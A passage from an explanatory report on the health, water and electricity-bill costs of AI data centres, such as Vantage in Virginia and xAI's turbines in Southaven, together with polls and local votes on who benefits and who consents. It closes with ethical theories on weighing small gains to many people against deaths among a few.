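Fairfax County, next to Loudoun, accounts for 38% of total exposure, so this method gives about five deaths a year for the whole region. The published figure of 3.4 to 6.5 deaths a year comes from COBRA, a simpler screening tool from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with its own model of how pollution spreads. Its low and high figures reflect different studies of how deadly particles are. The dollar figure also depends on valuing each death at about $14.5 million. At the $10 million that Muller used for the national estimate, the damage would be $38–69 million.

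The estimate doesn't identify who will die. The added risk in Sterling is an average, about as large as an American's yearly risk of dying in a house fire. An old man with heart disease faces a much higher added risk than a healthy child, although the formula gives both the same number. If he has a heart attack, no doctor can tell whether the turbines caused it. The estimate also doesn't show whether the people who die early lose weeks or decades of life. The formula probably overstates the total a little, since people near the site are younger than the national average.

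### The regulator's objections

In April, Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), which issued the permit, disputed the estimate in its *Stationary Source Assessment* (2026). It calculated that in 2025 the site emitted 69% of the fine particles and 47% of the nitrogen oxides that the permit allows. Nobody had tested the turbines for particles, so DEQ multiplied the permitted hourly rate by the hours they ran, and actual particle emissions could be lower. Scaling the estimate to 69% reduces it to 2.3–4.5 deaths a year.

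DEQ also found that InMAP had predicted at least five times as much pollution as the EPA's preferred model at another plant, and concluded that the health estimates for Vantage were at least ten times too high. This conclusion goes further than DEQ's evidence, which compares two models at one location and includes no measurements. If DEQ is right about the factor of five, and it also applies to COBRA, the site causes about 0.5 to 0.9 deaths a year. A range of 0.5 to 4.5 would cover both sides' arguments for the site as it ran in 2025.

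Monitoring data can't settle whether the turbines have raised particle levels in Loudoun County. The average level at the county's monitor fell from 8.2 micrograms per cubic metre in 2023, when smoke from Canadian wildfires raised it, to 6.4 in 2024, the year the turbines started. The predicted rise across the county is 0.034 micrograms, about one-fiftieth of that drop, so a real increase could go undetected. The site is predicted to add about 0.5% to the particles already in Loudoun's air, or 2% in Sterling.

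DEQ noted that Loudoun is among the healthiest counties in Virginia, but its figures run only to 2023, before the turbines started. Its better argument is that the evidence of harm from particles is less certain at levels as low as Loudoun's. The Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) replied that DEQ had only checked whether the site obeyed the rules, while its own study examined how the emissions would affect people's health. A site can meet every limit and still cause some deaths, because the EPA does not set its limits at zero risk.

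DEQ began placing air sensors around Loudoun and a neighbouring county in March. That month, Vantage still planned to switch to grid power, but the date depends on when the local utility, Dominion, upgrades its transmission lines. Another developer in Loudoun has proposed 23 gas turbines, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers*.

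### The same modellers, two very different results

EmPower produced both the Southaven and the Loudoun estimates, so differences in method probably explain little of the gap between them.

| | Southaven, 41 planned turbines | Vantage, 8 turbines and 51 diesel generators |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine capacity | About 1,200 MW | 132 MW |
| Fine particles the permit would allow or allows, per year | Nearly 20 tons | 56.5 tons |
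| Largest local rise, micrograms per cubic metre | 0.5 | 0.137 |
| Health damage a year | $30–44 million | $53–99 million |
| Damage per megawatt | $25,000–37,000 | $400,000–750,000 |

Vantage does more damage in total because its permit allows more particles and because the Washington suburbs lie downwind. About 2.5 million people live where the modelled rise exceeds 0.01 micrograms. But the worst-affected residents near Southaven would face nearly four times the added risk of someone in Sterling. A regulator would start with Vantage to prevent the most deaths, or with Southaven to protect the most exposed people.

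The people living near the two sites also differ. Cork told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health in *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers* that those worst affected near Southaven have lower incomes and more asthma. The most exposed neighbourhoods around Vantage have a median household income of $136,000, well above Virginia's $100,600, although 40% of their residents are Hispanic, four times the state's share.

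### Water in Santiago and in Georgia

Santiago, Chile, is in a dry region, where data centres compete for water with people who already depend on it. In 2024, Chile's Second Environmental Court required the environmental assessment of the city's Cerrillos data-centre project to take account of climate effects, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*.

An assessment of this kind is a forecast, so the case does not provide evidence of measured harm. The ruling still matters, because a permit based on past rainfall can allow too much pumping if the climate becomes drier. Suppose rain returns 100 units of water a year to an aquifer, existing users take 80 and a data centre would take 15. Total pumping would be 5 units below the supply. If the supply fell to 80, the same pumping would drain the aquifer by 15 units a year, and farmers and households would face the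 shortage along with the data centre.

In a January 2026 letter to three US senators, Google (2026) wrote that its data centre in Douglas County, Georgia, cools its machines with treated wastewater. The company said it paid for a plant that processes about 30% of the local water authority's wastewater for this purpose. If the account is accurate, the data centre leaves drinking water for residents.

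This account comes from Google and covers only water. The company's letter gives no figures for the jobs or tax revenue that the site brought to the county, though Google acknowledges in it that local governments often reduce data centres' property taxes for a set period. A full judgement would need to include the taxes the county collected, the taxes it gave up and the number of permanent jobs. It would also need to include pollution elsewhere, because Georgia's utility has linked the growth of data centres to keeping coal and gas plants available.

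Some of Google's other data centres use no water for cooling. Google says its site in Mesa, Arizona, is one of them, so critics who treat the site's large water permit as its actual consumption are wrong.

### How a data centre changes other people's electricity bills

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. A utility recovers its fixed costs, such as those of power lines and plants, from its customers. If these costs come to $600 million a year and the utility sells 10 TWh, each kilowatt-hour includes 6 cents of fixed costs. Suppose a data centre then buys another 2 TWh a year and everyone pays the same rate.

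| New lines and plants needed for the data centre, per year | Fixed cost per kWh | Change for an average household, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 cents | Saves $106 |
| $120 million | 6 cents | No change |
| $240 million | 7 cents | Pays $106 more |

A data centre lowers electricity bills if the grid has spare capacity, and raises them if the grid needs new equipment that costs more per kilowatt-hour than the old. Regulators can avoid the increase by charging the data centre for the new equipment. Ohio has introduced special tariffs for data centres to do this.

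Scarcity also raises bills through the wholesale price of electricity. In many regions, power plants sell into a market where the most expensive plant needed sets the price for all. If a data centre raises demand just enough to require a plant that costs $70 per megawatt-hour instead of $40, every buyer pays $70 for that hour, not just the data centre. Charging the data centre for its own power line does not prevent this. The extra cost shrinks only when someone builds more supply or the data centre uses less power at busy times.

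Google told the senators that its data centres' steady demand helps spread fixed costs over more customers. It cited Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that found that since 2019, average electricity prices had fallen in states where demand grew faster, such as Virginia and North Dakota. This is good evidence that growth in demand need not raise prices, but weaker evidence about household bills. Large customers usually pay lower rates, so adding many of them can lower the average price while every household's rate stays the same. For example, if households and businesses each use 5 TWh, at 16 and 10 cents per kWh respectively, the average price is 13 cents. Adding 5 TWh of data-centre use at 8 cents lowers the average to 11.3 cents, even if households and businesses still pay the same rates.

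The research also covers years when the grid may have had more spare capacity than it does now. AFP's *AI giants promise Trump to pay for increased energy needs* (2026) reports that demand has outgrown new supply and that prices have risen sharply in many parts of the United States as a result. Google says it asks utilities for contracts that hold it to its forecasts, pays for the new infrastructure it requires and can cut its use when the grid is strained. These protections are sensible, but Google also says that most terms of its supply agreements are confidential, which means customers mostly can't check them, although regulators can.

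In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is to build about $20 billion of power infrastructure for a Meta data centre. Entergy says the project will save other customers $4 billion over two decades. Harress reports that at a hearing on 7 October 2026, an Entergy executive conceded that those savings are not guaranteed and that other customers could pay part of the cost. This could happen if Meta left early, or even if it stayed for its full 20-year contract, because some of the plants would not be paid off by then.

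If Entergy paid off the whole $20 billion in equal parts over 30 years, $6.7 billion would be unpaid after 20 years, more than the promised savings. The plants could still supply other customers, so not all of this would be a loss. Whether those customers benefited would depend on whether they needed the power and how much it cost by then.

### The pledge of March 2026

On 4 March 2026 the White House announced that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon had agreed to pay for the power their data centres need. The companies promised to finance new generating capacity when they build a data centre and to cover the cost of upgrading the grid. The White House said Americans would not bear these costs. The programme also includes local hiring and training.

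Seven months later, Entergy's admission showed how a signatory's data centre could still leave other customers with a bill. It doesn't prove that Meta has broken its promise, because no customer has yet paid for the risk Entergy described. Meta could keep the promise there by agreeing to pay whatever is still owed on the plants when its contract ends. Elsewhere, readers can check the pledge by looking at the contracts and tariffs that regulators approve to see who pays if a data centre closes early or uses less power than expected.

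xAI's turbines expose another gap. A company that generates its own electricity may protect its neighbours' bills almost completely, as the pledge intends, while its exhaust harms their health. The pledge covers the cost of power, and most of the dispute in Southaven is about pollution and noise.

### How typical are these places?

These sites are not a fair sample of American data centres, let alone the world's. Southaven attracted reporters because it was extreme, the Piedmont Environmental Council chose Vantage because it was the first data centre in Loudoun to run full-time on gas, and Google chose which successes to describe to the senators. Generalising from them would be misleading. If each of the 2,800 or so sites in Muller's national study caused 3.4 to 6.5 deaths a year, the total would be 9,500 to 18,200, but Han and colleagues estimated 433 deaths from all American data centres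 in 2023.

Case studies are good evidence that something can happen and of how it happens. The Southaven case shows that a company can assemble a power plant faster than regulators and courts respond to it, which a national average would not reveal. But a case study can't show what would have happened otherwise. Without the turbines, Southaven might have had cleaner air and less investment, or the company might have built the same plant in another poor neighbourhood.

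To find out how common these problems are, researchers could pick a few hundred sites at random from a national list. For each, they would record the power source, the measured emissions, the number of people downwind, the taxes paid and waived, the number of permanent jobs, and who pays for the grid connection.

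## Usage records and surveys on who gains and who agrees

Usage records and opinion surveys cover whole countries, so they give a broader but less detailed picture of who gains from AI and who accepts its costs than case studies of a few communities do.

### Who uses AI, and how much

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) has the widest count of users. It estimates that, in the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North (broadly the richer countries) had used a generative AI product, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives 24.7% and 14.1% for the second half of 2025, so the gap grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points. In Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), the United Arab Emirates ranks first at 70.1%, while the United States ranks only 21st at 31.3%, despite being home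 to the leading developers.

The Global South still has more users because it has far more people. Microsoft estimated that roughly one in six people worldwide were users in late 2025. An average that low implies that about three-quarters of working-age people live in the South, which would give it around two-thirds of all users.

Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connectivity or computing they would need to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Language also affects use. People in Malawi and Laos use AI less than expected given their countries' income and internet access. In early 2026 use grew most in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, partly because models had become better at Asian languages. This growth is some of the better evidence that improving models widens access, although developers might get the same result by training a smaller model on more Thai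 text.

Microsoft's measure counts someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. Anthropic measures how much people use its model, Claude, and reports that the United States accounts for 21.6% of that use, followed by India and then Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Only about 4% of the world's working-age people live in the United States. Electricity use depends on the amount of computing, so rich countries probably cause a larger share of AI's emissions than their share of users suggests.

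In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that the most common uses of Claude were still mostly coding, and that the tasks people gave it tended to need more education than the average task in the economy. NeuronFeed (2026) summarises Anthropic's figures for February, when the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai, down from 24% in November, and more of the tasks were ones that lower-paid workers do. Part of this came from personal questions about sport and home maintenance, so the shift is weak evidence that low-paid workers are gaining at work.

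AI could still narrow differences between workers in the same job. In the customer-support trial, the less experienced agents improved most. If that pattern is common, AI may bring new support agents closer to experienced ones while doing little for cleaners and farm workers.

### Users, workers and owners

Usage records don't show who keeps the gain. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a legal document from $100 to $60. If the firm still charges $100, its owners gain $40. If competitors force the price down to $60, customers gain the $40. If the firm raises pay, workers get some of it. In the Danish payroll records, pay did not change even for heavy users, so any gain there went to someone else, took a form other than pay or was very small.

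Investors have not secured their share of the gains either. The largest American technology companies have allocated $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, mostly for data centres, according to Fortune (2026), and they have yet to earn most of it back. While a company offers a chatbot free, its investors pay for the chips and electricity, and users keep whatever value they get from the answers.

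Neither prices nor GDP captures this benefit. Economists can estimate it by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a month. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), or some 65 million people. If each of them valued access at $10 a month more than they pay, the gain would be about $8 billion a year. Muller estimates the damage from AI's share of American data-centre electricity at $3.7 billion, which the users' gain would match if they valued access at just under $5 a month more than they pay. The $10 is an assumption, and a full total would subtract what the service costs the company and add the gains to less frequent users and people abroad.

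Many Americans expect AI to benefit high earners and technology giants while putting low-paid workers at risk, according to an Economist/YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. Nearly two-thirds doubt that the gains will be widely shared, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October the polling firm CivicScience asked more than 7,300 adults about six possible effects of AI, and only faster economic growth scored positively, according to Berkowitz's *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026). These answers are forecasts by people who can't see company accounts, so they are better evidence of distrust than of who will gain.

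### Who hosts the computing

Only 32 countries, about 16% of the world's total, host data centres specialised for AI, and the United States and China have over 90% of that capacity. These United Nations University figures come from UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a press release on the June report by Aczel and colleagues. More than 150 countries have little or no such computing of their own.

People in those countries can still use a chatbot that runs in Virginia. But their governments lack control, because a foreign company could raise its prices or withdraw, and the tax revenue and engineering jobs go elsewhere. The United States and China also get most of the local smoke and strain on power grids, though. The countries without data centres face other harms, including warming, the mining of minerals for chips and, in some low-income economies, the processing of discarded hardware.

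Mir Matin, a co-author of the UN University report, says that people near data centres are "not necessarily the ones using the AI being run there". This is more likely to be true in Querétaro, Mexico, where data centres use water during long droughts, than in the United States. According to Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026), 73% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in July used AI at least once a month. Most Americans who live near a data centre therefore probably get some benefit from AI. Their complaint is that they get the same benefit as everyone else but far more noise and exhaust.

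### Does cheap AI help poor countries most?

Optimists argue that cheap AI advice is most valuable to people who have no other adviser. A patient in Boston can usually see a doctor, but a clinical officer in Nairobi may have no specialist to ask. At Penda Health, the model cost four cents a patient. Pessimists reply that richer countries are adopting AI faster, so the gap between countries will widen.

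The two claims are about different quantities, which a simple formula combines:

Average gain per person = share of people who use AI × gain per user

At early 2026 rates, a user in the Global South would have to gain about 1.8 times as much as a user in the North for the two averages to be equal. Whether that is realistic depends on the kind of gain. An hour saved is worth roughly an hour's pay, so time savings are worth more in high-wage countries. Advice that people could not otherwise get may be worth more in poor countries, especially if it prevents a death.

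The pessimists have stronger evidence so far, because Microsoft has measured the widening gap in use, while the case for larger gains per user consists mostly of promising examples. The randomised trial at Penda did not show that patients recovered more often. In some of the least developed countries, fewer than 10% of working-age people use AI, so most people there are exposed to some of the warming but get no direct benefit. Cheaper models will not help them much until they have electricity and an internet connection.

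### What people think of AI in general

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that all recruited people at random. Polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up, so its results deserve a little more caution. The table includes three of the five surveys and a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

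| Poll, 2026 | Adults asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | What will AI's impact on the US be over ten years? | 39% negative, 18% positive, 35% equal |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does AI make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally both |
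| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI developing too quickly or too slowly? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about 25% the right pace |

The share with a positive view ranges from 9% to 34%, largely because some pollsters offer a middle answer and many people choose it. The direction is the same in every survey. Pew found about two people more concerned than excited for every one more excited than concerned in 2021, and more than five by 2026.

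These questions measure general attitudes to AI. None of them is about electricity, pollution or who pays, and someone who answers "too quickly" may be thinking about jobs or privacy. *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, covers 13 specific areas. Medical research was the only one in which more people expected AI to do good (57%) than harm (16%). For environmental protection, 15% expected good and 48% harm, and for household utility costs, 14% expected good and 38% harm. On this evidence, Americans tend to agree with the industry about medicine and with its critics about the environment.

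In September, Gallup reported that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it had polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Within the United States, however, heavy users were less pessimistic. Of these users, 29% expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Both findings can be true because rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides how often people use AI.

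### What people think of a data centre nearby

Americans are more hostile to data centres than to AI itself, though the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Poll, 2026 | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | New data centres "in your area" | 49% oppose, 21% support, 30% neither |
| Quinnipiac, March | An AI data centre in their community | 65% oppose |
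| Annenberg, June–July | New data centres "in your area" | 61% oppose, 14% support, 25% neither |
| Verasight, July | Continuing to build more in the US | 62% oppose, 38% support |

Annenberg's spring survey and the Quinnipiac poll took place within weeks of each other, but their results differ by 16 points. In Annenberg's survey, 30% chose "neither" and 70% of the rest were opposed, so the middle option alone could account for the gap. Quinnipiac also used the term "AI data center", which may put people off. Respondents objected mainly to electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard (2026).

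The rise in Annenberg's figure from 49% to 61% is much firmer, because the wording stayed the same and 93% of the first group answered again. Respondents' views of AI hardly changed over the same four months. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) shows that people's attitudes to a data center near their home can change separately from their attitudes to AI.

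Many people's support for a local data centre depends on its effect on their energy bills. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it, whereas the other polls found more opposition than support. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports that the polling project Navigator tested several approaches to building data centres in December 2025, and the most appealing one protected consumers from both high costs and environmental harm. Many people's opposition therefore seems to depend on the terms, and residents might answer a yes-or-no poll differently if they had seen the tax agreement, the pollution limits and the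 effect on bills.

Few respondents live near a data centre. Fortune cites an advisory firm's finding that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. This figure means little without the share of supporters who live near one, though defenders could use it to dismiss the opposition as uninformed. If that share is also 8%, neighbours are no more or less opposed than anyone else. A survey of people living within a few miles of existing sites would be far better evidence of whether those who bear the harm accept it.

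Heavy users of AI oppose local data centres about as often (60%) as people who never use it (64%). Someone can consistently approve of a use and object to a site, though critics of these users may call this hypocritical. One person's use has almost no effect on whether a company builds there, so using a chatbot does not mean agreeing to the site. But if every county refuses, users may lose the service, or the company may build where residents have less power to object.

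### Cancelled projects and moratoria

Opponents blocked or stalled at least 48 data center projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025, according to a May article in Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, a June article in Fortune (2026) reports. Outright cancellations are rarer. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) cites counts of two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025.

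The dollar totals exaggerate what opponents have prevented, because they are the values of announced plans, and a delayed project may still go ahead or move elsewhere. Local opposition is also only one cause of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to half of the projects due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. Even so, companies added record capacity in 2025. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began within weeks.

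On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). This first statewide moratorium lasts up to a year (ABC News, 2026, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*). Maine's legislature had approved one earlier, but the governor vetoed it. By July, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres. AI's supporters feared that New York's example would embolden Democrats elsewhere (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). In Ireland, the national grid operator has paused new data centre approvals around Dublin until 2028.

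A moratorium can reflect what residents want, but it can also be a practical response to a full grid, as in Dublin, so it is weaker evidence of consent than a vote.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

Local ballots are the strongest evidence of what residents will accept, because voters decide on a specific rule or site and the result usually takes effect. On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

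| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial bans | 17 | Approved |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, votes on large projects or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Rezoning, permission for a site or terms for a developer | 6 | Defeated |
| Non-binding statements of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

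Harwood is the exception, because defeating the review requirement favoured developers. Voters had also backed limits in all six local contests earlier in the year, and three more were due in December.

Some local limits still allow data centres on terms that residents accept. Perry, Ohio, will require developers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. Grove City, Ohio, will let voters decide on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

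The 40-to-1 result is a poor estimate of national opinion. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, and measures like these rarely reach the ballot unless a proposed site has already caused a dispute.

Ballots also do not show why people voted as they did. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters raised concerns about electricity costs and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also reports anger over pollution, which Black environmental organisers have campaigned about for years. A regulator needs to know which reason matters most, because a special tariff could protect household bills without making the air cleaner.

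Only people inside the town or county could vote. A ban in an Ohio township may spare families downwind in the next county, who would have been exposed if the vote had gone the other way.

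## Ethical theories on small gains to many and large harms to a few

A vote can't settle whether a data centre is justified, because a majority can approve an unfair project or reject a fair one. Moral philosophers have proposed several ways to decide, and these can give different answers even when everyone agrees on the measured benefits and harms.

To compare the theories, suppose a data centre gives a million users a gain worth $100 each every year. Its exhaust causes five early deaths a year among a million other people, who live downwind and get nothing from it. Five is about the middle of the disputed estimate for the Vantage site in Virginia. In reality, many neighbours also use AI, but separating the groups makes the conflict clearer.

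### Adding up the gains and losses

Utilitarians judge an action by the total well-being it produces, whoever receives it. Cost-benefit analysis roughly applies the same idea, measuring well-being in money. Muller's value of $10 million a death puts the loss from the five deaths at $50 million. The users gain $100 million, so the data centre's net benefit is $50 million a year.

A utilitarian would reject an option with a positive total if another option had a higher one. Suppose filters costing $20 million a year would prevent four of the five deaths. The gains would fall to $80 million and the cost of the deaths to $10 million, leaving $70 million, compared with $50 million without the filters. A utilitarian would therefore permit the data centre only with the filters.

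An extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists can allow for this by multiplying each person's gain or loss by a distributional weight before adding them up:

Weight = (average income ÷ the person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. Every dollar counts the same at η = 0, while at η = 1 a dollar counts twice as much for someone on half the average income as it does for someone on the average income, and half as much for someone on twice the average. US budget officials recommended 1.4 in 2023, though the government has since withdrawn that guidance.

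| Assumption | η | Users' gains | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0 | $100 million | $50 million | +$50 million |
| Victims earn half the average | 1 | $100 million | $100 million | 0 |
| Victims earn half the average | 1.4 | $100 million | $132 million | −$32 million |
| Users earn twice the average, victims earn the average | 1 | $50 million | $50 million | 0 |

The two middle rows probably overstate the case against the data centre. Poor people will usually pay less to avoid a risk because they have less money. If people on half the average income would pay half as much, their own choices imply a value of $5 million per death, and a weight of 2 brings it back to $10 million. Using $10 million for everyone therefore already includes that weight, and doubling it counts the victims' poverty twice. The bottom row avoids this double counting. Someone could still defend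 the doubling by arguing that an early death is worse for people whose lives have already been harder.

Weights change how many users it takes to outweigh a death, but enough users always will. With ten million users instead of one million, the data centre would pass in every row.

### Whether the winners could compensate the losers

Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. This avoids comparing one person's well-being with another's. In the example, each neighbour runs a 1-in-200,000 risk of dying each year, which is valued at $50 if a death is valued at $10 million. The users could pay $50 each and keep the other $50, so the data centre passes even if they never pay.

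The economist Amartya Sen objected that the compensation test is redundant if the winners do compensate the losers, since everyone has then gained, and unconvincing if they don't. *So severe and close restraint*, a paper that discusses cost-benefit analysis and public health, sets out the broader complaint that adding up gains and losses allows a government to sacrifice some people's interests for larger benefits to others, and so ignores that they are separate people.

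Defenders of the test reply that governments make thousands of decisions, and people who lose from one will gain from others. This reply works when losses fall more or less at random, but not when the same neighbourhood gets the motorway, then the refinery, then the gas turbines. The test can encourage this pattern. If people in a poor area would accept $25 for the risk and people elsewhere would want $50, the same data centre has a net gain of $75 million in the poor area and $50 million elsewhere, so the poor area looks like the better site. Using one value of life for everyone removes this particular bias.

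Paying the neighbours would meet Sen's objection but raise another. Many people would accept $50 for a tiny risk of death, but hardly anyone would accept any sum to die for certain. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1978 that if planners knew the names of the people a project would kill, no payment could satisfy those people and the project would fail a cost-benefit test. It passes only because nobody knows who they are, which seems a poor reason to approve it.

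### Whether separate losses add up

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that losses to different people add up to a total. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance, although most people would save the five. He would do the same if it were fifty against one.

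If someone told David, the one person, that five deaths would be worse than his, he could ask "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as he would, and nobody would lose five. Taurek makes the same point about smaller harms, arguing that many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

On this reasoning, the number of users does not help justify the data centre. No user would lose more than $100 without it, and that is no reason to ask anybody to die. But the number of deaths would not matter either. A regulator choosing between a site that would kill one person and a site that would kill fifty should, on Taurek's argument, toss a coin, and few people would want that.

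Taurek thought that because a person may save their own arm instead of a stranger's life, an outsider with no special duties may make the same choice on their behalf. Parfit (1978) questioned this step in *Innumerate Ethics*, asking whether the two cases differ. One plausible difference is that the owner of the arm would bear the loss. If that difference matters, a user may be free to care more about their own convenience than about strangers, but a regulator, who loses nothing either way, doesn't have that excuse.

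T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a rule only on their own behalf, so small complaints cannot combine into a large one, but the theory still lets a regulator prefer fewer deaths. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon describes a man called Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

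The users in the example are in much the same position as the viewers. Each would lose $100 under a rule that prevented the data centre, but someone downwind would die under a rule that allowed it, so the rule that allows it is the one people could reasonably reject. If a data centre would kill somebody at every available site, contractualists can still choose the site with the fewest deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how with the example of a rescuer who can reach either one swimmer or five. A rescuer who tossed a coin would treat four of the five as if they weren't there, and each of those four could object on their own behalf.

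The theory has more trouble with harms that are nearly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, based on Parfit's work, of a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for a hundred years minus a day. If people's complaints can't be added together, the million should suffer, because each of them has a slightly smaller complaint. Most people find that absurd. A theory for pollution policy has to avoid this result, because regulators often choose between many moderately serious illnesses and a few slightly worse ones.

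### Adding up only comparable claims

Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve take a middle position, which Voorhoeve (2014) calls Aggregate Relevant Claims in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* On this view, smaller harms may be added up and weighed against a death only if each is serious enough to be compared with a death. Mild headaches therefore cannot outweigh a death, however many people have them, but enough cases of permanent disability can.

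Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for which smaller harms count against a stranger's death. A harm counts if the person facing it, caring about themselves as much as morality allows, could put avoiding it ahead of saving the stranger's life. Paraplegia counts because a person may spend their own money to avoid it even if that money could have saved a stranger's life. Headaches don't count because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one. Kamm's line is less fixed, because she thinks paraplegia is serious enough to count in some situations but not others.

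In an online survey that Voorhoeve reports, 64% of 532 people gave the answers this view implies. Another 31% said that no number of either harm could outweigh a life, and 4% said that enough of either could. Most of those surveyed were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the result shows that the view appeals to people who think about such questions but is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

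A gain of $100 is closer to curing a headache than to preventing paraplegia, so on this view the data centre is wrong however many users it has. The verdict would change if the same $100 million came from preventing 200 cases of paralysis a year, worth $500,000 each. Each of these gains is comparable to a life, and 200 of them might well outweigh five deaths. The verdict would also change if the government taxed away the users' $100 and spent it on treatment that saved more than five lives, but it must actually spend the money that way.

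The size of the harm matters too. Someone who would lose a few weeks of life has a weaker claim to protection than someone who would lose forty years, though even that claim is probably too strong for gains of $100 each to outweigh. Estimates of pollution deaths don't show whether the victims lose weeks or decades.

One objection to this view is that adding a third option can change how it ranks the first two. Enough headaches can outweigh a sprained ankle, but the headaches stop counting once somebody's life is also at stake. Voorhoeve defends this result, and a regulator who used the rule would have to accept it.

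### From headaches to deaths in small steps

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that nobody can consistently deny that enough small harms are worse than one large harm. Suppose enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through more serious injuries, until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, then some enormous number of headaches is worse than a death, a conclusion Norcross accepts.

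Norcross (1998) reaches a similar result in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. He argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because that risk would kill five people on average. He also argues that it is better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day. It follows that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

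There are three ways to respond to the argument that enough headaches can outweigh a death. One is to deny a step in the chain, as Dorsey (2009) does by arguing that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life. Norcross points out that, on this view, one case of some misfortune in the chain has to be worse than any number of slightly milder ones. Another is to deny that "worse than" carries over from step to step, which most philosophers find very hard to believe. The third is to accept the conclusion in theory but deny that it applies to the data centre, since companies and regulators have duties that a ranking of outcomes leaves out.

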